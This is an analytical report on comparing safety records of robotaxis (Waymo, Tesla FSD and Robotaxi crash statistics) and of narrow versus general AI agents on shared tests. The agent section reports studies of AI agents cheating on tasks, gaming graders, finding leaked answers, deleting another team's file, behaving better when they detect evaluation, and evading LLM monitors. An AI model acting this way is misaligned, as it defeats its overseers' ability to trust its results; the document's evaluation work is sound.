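The blend raises the Phoenix rate by half, from 2.90 to 4.37, which seems like a lot when chance alone would put the rate from 134 crashes between about 2.4 and 3.4. Phoenix's own record gets little weight because Jang estimated K from the differences between software versions and quarters within each city, which can vary for reasons other than chance. The 2.90 figure is the better measure of how often Waymo crashed in Phoenix, since 4.37 is a cautious forecast for someone setting a price. The forecast also depends on the model, and Jang's more elaborate version gives nearly full weight to the record of any combination of city and software version with many crashes.

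That version also estimates rates for cities where Waymo has no record. It scores how similar cities are by their roads, population, land use and human crash data, and gives the most weight to the closest matches. Boston's closest match is San Francisco, with a similarity of 0.87 out of 1. Jang's estimate for Boston has a median of 1.18 crashes per million miles and a 95 percent range of 0.14 to 8.3. The wide range fairly reflects how little anyone knows before Waymo has driven in a city. The median looks too low, since San Francisco's rate was 6.98. The Boston forecast appears to leave out the effect of the software version involved in nearly all the crashes, which multiplies the rate by about six in the model.

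The method assumes that whatever makes cities alike for human drivers also makes them alike for a robotaxi. Jang acknowledges that this could miss hazards specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. When Jang hid each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, models that let cities differ did far better than a model with a single rate for all. But using the similarity scores did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable, and Jang's simulations suggest it would take about twelve cities to show that the scores help.

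The mileage is also uncertain. Jang estimated that Waymo drove 7.3 million miles in Austin during those months by assuming that the city had a fixed 6.3 percent share of the fleet's total. But Austin's share was growing, and the city accounted for about a tenth of the miles Waymo added in the first half of 2026. Waymo therefore probably drove more miles in Austin than Jang estimated, and its crash rate there was probably lower than the 10.15 in the paper.

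Credibility weighting is a poor tool for ranking companies. With K at 56 million miles, the data from a newcomer that had driven 1 million miles would get a weight of less than 2 percent. The newcomer's estimate would come almost entirely from other fleets' data, so a dangerous newcomer would look about average.

### What happened when Waymo expanded

Published data cover Waymo's expansion into new cities much better than its expansion into new conditions.

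Atlanta is the newest city with results. In a June analysis of data through March, Waymo (2026) reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer airbag crashes there than human drivers would have had over the same 5.4 million miles. It also reported no serious-injury crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected for average drivers. That last result is weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because average drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

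Three months later, Waymo had recorded about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, or 0.81 per million. The whole interval, 0.33 to 1.67, is far below the human benchmark of 6.44, so Waymo's advantage over human drivers did carry over to Atlanta. It is still unclear whether Waymo drives better or worse there than in its older cities, because its overall rate of 0.67 falls inside the interval.

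Waymo says its performance held up as it joined its Bay Area zones together and began serving airports. Cumulative totals are a weak test of this because older miles dominate them. Subtracting the published totals through the end of March from those through the end of June isolates the newest miles, and gives about 28 injury crashes over roughly 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 162. That is an 83 percent reduction, within a few points because of rounding, compared with 82 percent before. The recent growth doesn't seem to have weakened Waymo's advantage on surface streets.

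These results may make expansion look somewhat safer than it is, since Waymo decides where and when to open. Waymo also publishes rates only for cities where it has enough miles for a statistical comparison, so the published rates cover the first months in a new city least well. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in February 2026 and had served nearly 150,000 by August, according to Waymo's *Dallas open to all* (2026), but the September data include no rate for the city. If the human injury rate in Dallas is like Austin's, fewer than a million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 18 million miles.

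Nobody can make even this rough comparison for freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles. The clearest public evidence on its freeway driving is the ban that Potter reported, which the California DMV imposed on November 11, 2026, mainly because Waymo's cars kept driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's record and its human benchmarks also lack driving in snow, because the cities in its data get so little of it.

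## Comparing narrow and general AI agents

Software agents are easier to compare fairly than robotaxis because evaluators can give them the same tasks. Two robotaxis can't meet the same cyclist at the same moment, so comparing them depends on adjusting for conditions. But an evaluator can give a narrow agent and a general agent the same refund requests, in identical copies of a company's order system, and count how many each gets right.

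Driving tests can only partly repeat the same conditions. Tesla's tests in Europe used fixed routes, but the traffic varied. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes could replay the same events with a different driver, but their accuracy depended on how well the simulator predicted other road users' reactions.

### Testing both agents on the same cases

Giving both agents the same cases removes differences in conditions and makes a small test more informative. Suppose both agents process the same 200 refund requests, and the narrow agent gets 8 wrong while the general agent gets 16 wrong.

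| | General agent right | General agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow agent right** | 182 | 10 |
| **Narrow agent wrong** | 2 | 6 |

The agents had the same result on 188 of the 200 requests, and those requests don't help to rank them. Of the other 12, the narrow agent was right on 10 and the general agent on 2. If the agents were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4 percent of the time. If each agent had instead been tested on its own random set of 200 requests, a gap this large would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time.

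In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests the safety of different agents on the same cases. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

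The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
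| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon is less certain. Each scenario counts for 4 percent of the average, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4.0 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference. Running that scenario more often would make its result more precise, but only adding scenarios would show whether the difference holds more generally. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

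The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan measures. In its test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, according to Faisal. A company whose agent reads email from strangers may care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

### What a shared test leaves out

All these models are general, and a buyer would use them for a particular mix of work, but Gray Swan's average weights every scenario equally. Suppose a model cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, for a score of 8 percent. If 40 percent of a company's tasks resemble those two, the model might cheat on 40 percent of the company's work. Since Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, an evaluator can reweight them to match a different mix, as in direct standardization. This works only if the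 environments resemble the company's own.

A task's difficulty can matter as much as its type. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use software tools, found that models which almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. One suggested explanation is that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, two agents could perform equally well on an easy shared test but differ widely on harder tasks. The surrounding software also mattered, as simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

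An agent's instructions can change its test results even when the tasks stay the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0 percent with the ordinary instructions and 8.5 percent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more often when instructed not to. To learn how an agent will behave in a company's service, evaluators should therefore test it with that company's instructions.

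Cheating can also inflate scores for competence. With the ordinary instructions, the models in that study passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents that had looked up published solutions or gamed the grading. Researchers had to fix three leaks on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of test results: agents could open a file that contained the answers, learn from a file path which test they were taking, and find the answers on public websites. This is a particular problem when comparing narrow with general agents, because a general agent with a web browser may find the answers online, while a narrow agent without one has to solve the tasks itself.

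A test can also miss some of the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model as a monitor to search for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. It treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. Missed cases can change the ranking if one model's cheating is harder to detect. For example, if one model cheats in 5 percent of runs and another in 7 percent, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the first model's cheating but only 60 percent of the second's, the reported rates will be 4.5 and 4.2 percent, and the model that cheats more will rank above the other.

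Many tests also run each agent alone, while companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents in all. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a team, and a model that cheats slightly more often than another when alone might cheat much more often in a team.

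A test gets closer to real use when the shared cases come from an agent's actual work. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. Both models faced the same tasks, so their flag counts can be compared directly. The result applies only to the kind of work that OpenAI gives Codex internally. OpenAI also warns that models may recognize when they are being evaluated, and a model that behaves better during tests would look safer than it is.

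### Specialized and general systems in medicine

Medical studies have compared specialized and general systems on the same questions, with conflicting results. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared three general models with OpenEvidence, a specialized tool that answers doctors' clinical questions. The study used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, rewritten and with identifying details removed. In their own specialties, 149 practicing physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written which.

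The main measure was the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

| System | Win difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.3 to 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −9.5 to 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −29.1 to −13.3 |

The specialized tool also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. When the physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0 percent of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7 percent, and called the rest ties. But the win difference doesn't measure how often either system fails, because the figures could be the same whether both were nearly always right or both were often wrong.

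Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, which may explain part of its low score. Length cannot explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

The study's questions may favor OpenEvidence because they came from people who had chosen to use it. Doctors who had learned that it handles drug questions well, for example, might ask it more of those and take other questions elsewhere, much as drivers switch on an assistance feature where it works best. OpenEvidence also sent out the survey, and about half of the graders had accounts with it. Feng and colleagues therefore also used 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created. OpenEvidence's win difference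 for accuracy fell to 14.1 on those questions. It was also smaller but still positive among graders who didn't use the tool. These checks make it unlikely that the choice of questions and graders explains the whole advantage.

A study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion. According to TechTarget, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and another specialized tool, UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that general models learn from large public datasets that include medical exams, so they may have already seen some of the questions. OpenAI's role in creating HealthBench could also have helped its model.

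Those objections don't fully resolve the conflict. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that the general models also did better on real queries from clinicians, which are less likely to be in their training data. Newer general models can't explain the conflict either, since Feng and colleagues tested later versions of GPT and Claude and found the specialized tool ahead. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, or the choice of questions and graders may have made the difference. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the *Nature Medicine* result as contested and argues that the more important question is how these tools affect patients. For now, the evidence doesn't show that specialized medical tools are generally better or worse than general models.

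The choice of grader can change a ranking. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison with the three general models as judges. The models' rankings mostly matched the physicians' on which system was best, but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. An evaluator who uses a model as a judge should at least avoid one that is also being evaluated.

A specialized product is often a general model inside additional software, so "narrow" and "general" may describe the software more than the model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than their underlying models alone. But in some settings the agents used more than ten times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models process and customers pay for, and took more than twice as long.

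### Whether an agent succeeds every time

A single run shows whether an agent completed a task once. A company that handles the same kind of request every day also needs to know whether the agent would succeed again. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of their runs across 100 tasks. Agent X always succeeds on 80 of the tasks and always fails on the other 20, while Agent Y has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on each task.

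| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five of five runs | 80 | 33 |
| Tasks completed in at least one of five runs | 80 | almost 100 |

X is easier to use safely, because the company can learn which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Y may be more useful to a programmer who can check each result and try again.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind Princeton's tracker, ran 15 models five times on every task. To measure the consistency of the outcome, they used this formula for each task and averaged the results:

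consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. X would score 1, while Y's true score would be 0.36. (Five runs make an agent look somewhat steadier than it is, so Y's measured score would average about 0.49.)

The consistency scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores alone can't be used to judge competence, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7 percent, had a consistency of 0.80, higher than most other agents. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt a task.

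The study tested agents on a simulated airline service desk, where they change bookings and issue refunds, and on 165 open-ended assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the open-ended ones. The same models did both, so differences between models don't explain the gap. Structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier, which would help narrow agents, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the two tests may also differ in difficulty. They used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest, and they ran each test with only one set of surrounding software.

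They also reworded each task's instructions as real customers would, without changing the meaning. Averaged over both kinds of work, the agents on the tracker kept 76 to 96 percent of their original accuracy. A company that tests a narrow agent with its own staff's neatly written requests might overestimate how well the agent will handle requests from the public.

### Tasks, steps, hours and users

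Once agents are deployed, they no longer receive the same cases, so the evaluator again has to choose a measure of exposure. For example, a narrow agent might answer short customer requests while a general agent does longer projects for a few office workers.

| | Narrow agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Steps per task | 4 | 60 |
| Minutes per task | 1 | 30 |
| Users | 80,000 | 500 |
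| Failed tasks | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| **Failures per 100 tasks** | **2** | **15** |
| **Failures per 1,000 steps** | **5.0** | **2.5** |
| **Failures per 100 hours** | **120** | **30** |
| **Failures per 100 users** | **2.5** | **300** |

The narrow agent looks far better than the general agent per task and per user, but worse per step and per hour. This is because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 0.5 percent chance of ruining the task, a 4-step task fails 2 percent of the time and a 60-step task fails 26 percent of the time. The general agent failed only 15 percent of its tasks, which implies a lower failure rate per step than the narrow agent's.

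Failures per task is usually the best measure for someone who needs the work done, provided the tasks are similar. Failures per step is useful to engineers but easy to distort, since one agent may run ten actions as a single short program while another logs them as ten steps. Failures per hour depends on the speed of the computer. If a faster computer halves the time per task, the hourly rate doubles, although the agent makes no more mistakes per task. Failures per user shows how often a customer will be let down over a month, but it depends on how much each person relies on the agent as well as on the agent's quality.

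An evaluator can compare agents on tasks of different lengths by grouping the tasks according to how long a skilled person would take. This measure of difficulty doesn't depend on how either agent does the work. The rate of a specific harm is best measured per opportunity for it, such as wrong payments per thousand payments. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tests. An agent that only answers baggage questions can't make that mistake, so a low violation rate per task would reflect its permissions.

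Choosing a realistic mix of tasks requires data on what people ask agents to do, and companies seldom release it. The OpenEvidence questions are a partial exception. The most common topic was treatments and their side effects, followed by patient evaluation and management, then diagnosis and prognosis. These proportions are only a rough guide to the real mix. OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day. Feng and colleagues sampled 3,600 across 36 specialties and kept the 620 that a suitable physician had rated, so a specialty whose doctors answered the survey more readily would be overrepresented.

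Usage logs from two products also record different work. EMARKETER reports that clinicians often use general and specialized tools for different tasks, so a difference between the tools' failure records could come from the questions they were asked. The users' language can matter too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* describes a study of translated medical cases in which some models did worse in Polish than in English, while others did about equally well in both. A ranking based on English cases might therefore not hold for a clinic that works in Polish.

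### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

Like the federal crash reports, public databases of AI failures lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorized access. A language model sorted the reports, rating 121 as severe and 1,468 as having done no real damage, and nobody has verified the events.

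The collection shows what can go wrong, and it could help an evaluator decide which failures to test for. It can't show which company's agents fail most often, because it doesn't include how much people use each one. Usage alone wouldn't be enough either, as this invented example shows:

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports of failures | 900 | 150 |
| Agent tasks | 600 million | 50 million |
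| Reports per million tasks | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Share of failures that users report publicly | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| **Failures per million tasks** | **1,500** | **15,000** |

P has six times as many reports as Q but half as many per task, and its failure rate is a tenth of Q's, so it has five times as many reports per failure. This difference might arise if P's customers are programmers who discuss problems online, while Q's agents answer calls from the public. Reward Hacking in the Wild takes its reports from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, so it probably includes far more failures of coding agents than of telephone agents.

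An evaluator could estimate the missing reporting rate by checking a random sample of each company's completed tasks and finding what share of the failures had been reported. But a sample large enough for this would also give the failure rate directly, so the evaluator would no longer need the public reports for the ranking.

### Choosing an agent for a refund desk

In the earlier test, the narrow agent got 96 percent of refunds right and the general agent got 92 percent. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, of which 600 are refunds and 400 are other tasks, such as changing an address or tracing a parcel. The narrow agent hands all the other tasks to people. The general agent attempts them and gets 70 percent right.

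| Per 1,000 requests | Narrow agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds wrong | 24 | 48 |
| Other tasks wrong | 0 | 120 |
| **Total failures** | **24 (2.4%)** | **168 (16.8%)** |
| **Hand-offs to people** | **400 (40%)** | **0** |

The general agent's total failure rate is seven times the narrow agent's (16.8 versus 2.4 percent), but on refunds, which both attempt, it is only twice as high. Most of the general agent's failures come from tasks the narrow agent never tries. A risk-coverage curve describes the same trade-off between coverage and errors.

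Which one the company should use depends on the cost of a failure, F, and of a hand-off, H. If the two agents cost the same to run and people handle the handed-off requests correctly, the total costs are:

narrow agent: 24F + 400H

general agent: 168F

The narrow agent is cheaper when 144F is more than 400H, which means a failure costs more than about 2.8 times as much as a hand-off. If each hand-off takes $5 worth of a person's time, the break-even cost of a failure is about $14. Overpaying a customer by $200 would cost well over that, while a wrong answer about opening hours might cost less.

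The people who take the handed-off requests also make mistakes. If they get 10 percent wrong, that adds 40 failures to the narrow agent's total, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.8 to 3.8. If they got 36 percent wrong, the two options would have the same number of failures, and the company would gain nothing by paying for the hand-offs.

Which agent is cheaper also depends on the mix of requests. If 90 percent of requests were refunds instead of 60, the narrow agent would be cheaper once a failure cost more than 1.5 times as much as a hand-off. With only 30 percent refunds, that threshold would be 3.2 times. A seasonal rush of returns could therefore change which agent is the better choice, even if neither agent changed.

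The company may also have a third option, sending refunds to the narrow agent and everything else to the general one. That would produce 144 failures and no hand-offs, which is better than using the general agent for everything, as long as the requests can be sorted reliably and running both agents costs little extra. The company then only has to decide whether the general agent or people should handle the other 400 requests. The general agent would fail on 120 of them, and using people would require 400 hand-offs, so people are cheaper when a failure costs more than 3.3 times as much as a hand-off.

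The general agent could also hand over only the requests it is likely to get wrong. Princeton's tracker measures how well agents recognize their likely mistakes by estimating how often an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence levels would score 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which completed 80 percent of its tasks, had one of the two lowest scores.

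A typical score on the tracker is about 0.65. If an agent with that score handed over the 200 of the 400 non-refund requests it was least sure about, it might catch 80 of its 120 failures, compared with 60 if it chose at random. With the narrow agent handling refunds, the company would have 64 failures and 200 hand-offs in total. This is cheaper than giving all 400 requests to people as long as a failure costs less than five times as much as a hand-off. However, the agents on the tracker rated their confidence only after finishing a task. For a task such as canceling an order, the company would need that rating before the agent acts.

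## Two published driving claims worked through

Tesla executives have said that cars using FSD (Supervised) are up to ten times safer than human drivers. News reports in early 2026 said that Tesla's Robotaxis, which use a modified version of the same software, crash four to eight times as often as people. Both claims compare crashes that were counted differently, and the differences they report are much smaller when the crashes are counted the same way.

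### Where "10 times safer" came from

Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, made the claim on an earnings call in July 2025, according to a May 2026 Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished. The chair of Tesla's board repeated it that November. The claim meant that Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot went about ten times as far between crashes as the average US vehicle.

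For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. For the national average, Tesla says it divided the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes, those after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many cars are towed for a bent wheel or leaking radiator with no airbag deployed, so the national count includes much milder crashes.

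Tesla chose the tow-away database because the other two federal sources fit worse. One consists mostly of crashes without airbag deployments, and the other covers only deaths. But the tow-away database records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have counted airbag crashes for both its own cars and other vehicles. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found that the Teslas went about three times as far between airbag crashes as other vehicles. The comparison has other flaws, so Benedetti does not conclude that FSD is three times safer.

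In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures and began claiming that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's blog post based on federal data, reports that the claim had risen to nine times by November 2026. If the mismatch between airbags and tow trucks still inflates the result about threefold, the corrected figures are about 2.3 times fewer for the first claim and 3 times fewer for the second.

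| Comparison | Times fewer crashes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla airbag crashes against national tow-away crashes | 10 | FSD and Autopilot, claimed in 2025 |
| The same, without Autopilot | 7, later 9 | FSD, claimed from November 2025 |
| Airbag crashes on both sides | About 3 | FSD and Autopilot, by Benedetti's analysis |
| FSD against newer Teslas driven manually | 1.8 | FSD, from Tesla's November 2025 figures |
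| The same, by type of road | 1.7–3.2 | FSD in North America, from Tesla's European application |

The rows cover different products and periods, so they are not successive corrections to a single number. Still, every comparison that counts the same type of event on both sides gives a ratio of about three or less.

Another weakness is that the "US average" for city driving and for minor collisions is partly based on data from Teslas. Federal data do not divide crashes into highway and non-highway in the way Tesla does, so Tesla used the split among its own manually driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in those cars.

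### Comparing FSD with the same cars driven manually

The average US vehicle is 12.8 years old and the average Tesla is 4.1, according to figures Reuters obtained from S&P Global Mobility. Much of any safety advantage Teslas have over the national fleet could come from newer brakes, sensors and crash-avoidance features.

Tesla argues that the most direct and statistically valid comparison is between FSD and manual driving within its own fleet, because the same equipment records both. This is a good argument, since the cars are alike and a collision has to meet the same definition in both cases. Tesla reports the results by road type in its European application. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

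| Major collisions on | FSD compared with manual Teslas that have active safety features | FSD compared with manual Teslas that lack them | Manual Teslas with the features compared with those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% lower | 90% lower | 68% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower | 48% lower |
| Local access roads | 40% lower | 71% lower | 52% lower |

The last column compares newer and older cars, both driven without FSD. The newer cars had 48 to 68 percent fewer major collisions than the older ones. Differences in safety features, car age and owners' habits together had about as large an effect as FSD appears to have.

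Across road types, including highways, the reduction compared with cars that have active safety features ranges from 40 to 69 percent. If both groups drive the same mix of roads, the overall reduction must also fall within that range, so these data can't produce a ratio of seven or nine, however much of the driving is on highways.

*New Tesla FSD safety data*, which Koopman wrote when Tesla first claimed seven times fewer collisions, uses the same reasoning to get a factor of 1.8. FSD had gone 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

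### What could still explain the difference

Tesla's fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

Koopman's main objection is that FSD's miles are easier than those driven manually. For example, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving riskier for people, so the dangerous minutes that follow count as manual driving. FSD users may also differ from other drivers. Dividing FSD's 6.4 billion miles by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped for it gives only about 2,200 miles per car, so the miles may come mostly from a minority of owners with unusual habits. Koopman also criticizes Tesla's five-second window for attributing crashes to FSD, since a driver surprised by a hazard can take longer to respond.

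Another objection is that Tesla's data is missing some severe crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. These gaps make Teslas look safer against the national average. They matter less when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas, because data can also be lost in manual crashes. The effect largely cancels out unless data is lost more often with FSD on.

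One of Koopman's arguments doesn't work. Tesla's baseline has nearly three times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, whereas federal data show almost twice as many deaths per mile on rural roads as on urban ones. Koopman treats this as a nearly sixfold discrepancy. But both ratios can be right, because they compare different types of road and count different outcomes, airbag crashes in Tesla's data and deaths in the federal data. The related complaint that Tesla doesn't define "highway" clearly is fair. Interstates are far safer than ordinary state highways, and a category that mixes them could hide a large difference in where FSD drives.

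How much these problems matter depends on the road. Suppose that FSD's miles are easy enough for any driver to have 30 percent fewer crashes on them, and that a longer attribution window would add 15 percent to FSD's crashes. The corrected ratios of FSD's rate to the manual rate would be:

local access roads: 0.60 × 1.15 ÷ 0.70 = 0.99

arterial roads: 0.31 × 1.15 ÷ 0.70 = 0.51

FSD's advantage on local roads would disappear, but it would still have about half as many major collisions on arterial roads. Both corrections are hypothetical, but neither is extreme. Goodall's adjustment for road type alone removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage.

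Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, or might not. That conclusion is reasonable for local roads but seems too pessimistic about the arterial result, which only a strong bias would overturn.

### The deaths that Tesla doesn't count

Waymo has driven too few miles for a firm result on deaths, but Tesla's customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD on. At the US average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would have had about 82 deaths over that distance. That is enough to detect a large difference, although the benchmark should be lower because many FSD miles are on highways.

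Tesla publishes no such figure because, it says, a car's automatic report does not record whether anyone died. Koopman answers that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also check its own insurance business's records. Outsiders can't easily count these deaths themselves. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in November, but the federal records are redacted and may concern either Autopilot or FSD.

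Tesla says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the US. According to Reuters, that figure assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle on the road, including trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

### Is FSD getting worse?

Motorhead argues that FSD's record is deteriorating. Federal reports show 536 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems on highways from January to September 2026, up 160 percent from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186 percent. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles driven.

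Some of that would happen even if the software stayed the same. The non-highway share of FSD's miles rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in October 2026. If major collisions are 2.97 times as frequent off highways, as in Tesla's baseline, the crude rates on the two mixes (with the highway rate set to 1) are:

November 2025: 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 2.97 = 1.71

October 2026: 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 2.97 = 1.83

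The change in roads alone would raise the crude rate by about 7 percent. Any rise beyond that would need another explanation, such as worse software, less attentive drivers or harder streets within each category. To separate these, an evaluator would need the miles for each type of road over exactly the same months as the crashes.

### The claim that Robotaxis crash four to eight times as often

The opposite claim spread in February 2026. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) credits the calculation to the news site Electrek. The multiples come from two benchmarks for human drivers:

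| Benchmark | Miles per crash | Robotaxi's rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's safety report | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Crashes, attributed to NHTSA | 500,000 | 8.75 times, reported as 8 |

The 14 Robotaxi reports cover different kinds of events from either benchmark. Tesla defines a minor collision as an impact strong enough that the car nearly deploys its restraints, but the reports include a car that touched a wooden pole at 1 mile per hour.

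The second benchmark, 2 per million miles, also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Using the national figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles would reduce the multiple from 8.75 to 5.3.

The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and the rest is extrapolated. Paid miles exclude driving between passengers, but at least two of the crashes happened with no passenger aboard. If the cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones, they covered 1.2 million miles and crashed once every 86,000 miles.

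Even with exact mileage, 14 crashes are too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. The 95 percent interval for the expected number of crashes is 7.7 to 23.5, or one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles. The estimated rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with an interval of 9.6 to 29.

### How many of the 14 would a person have reported?

A better benchmark is the 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers in the Austin area. To use it, an evaluator has to estimate how many of the 14 Robotaxi crashes an ordinary driver would have reported.

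| Share that a person would have reported | Robotaxi crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 17.5 | 5.0 times |
| 22 percent, as in the IIHS study | 3.9 | 1.1 times |

The true figure should fall between these rows. The 22 percent comes from reports filed before June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of the lightest bumps. All of Tesla's crashes came after that change, so somewhat more than 22 percent of them were probably serious enough to report.

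In February, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could narrow the range, because Tesla had redacted the narrative in every crash report. It was the only operator of automated cars to do so. By May it had refiled the reports without the redactions, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* described each crash from July 2025 to March 2026.

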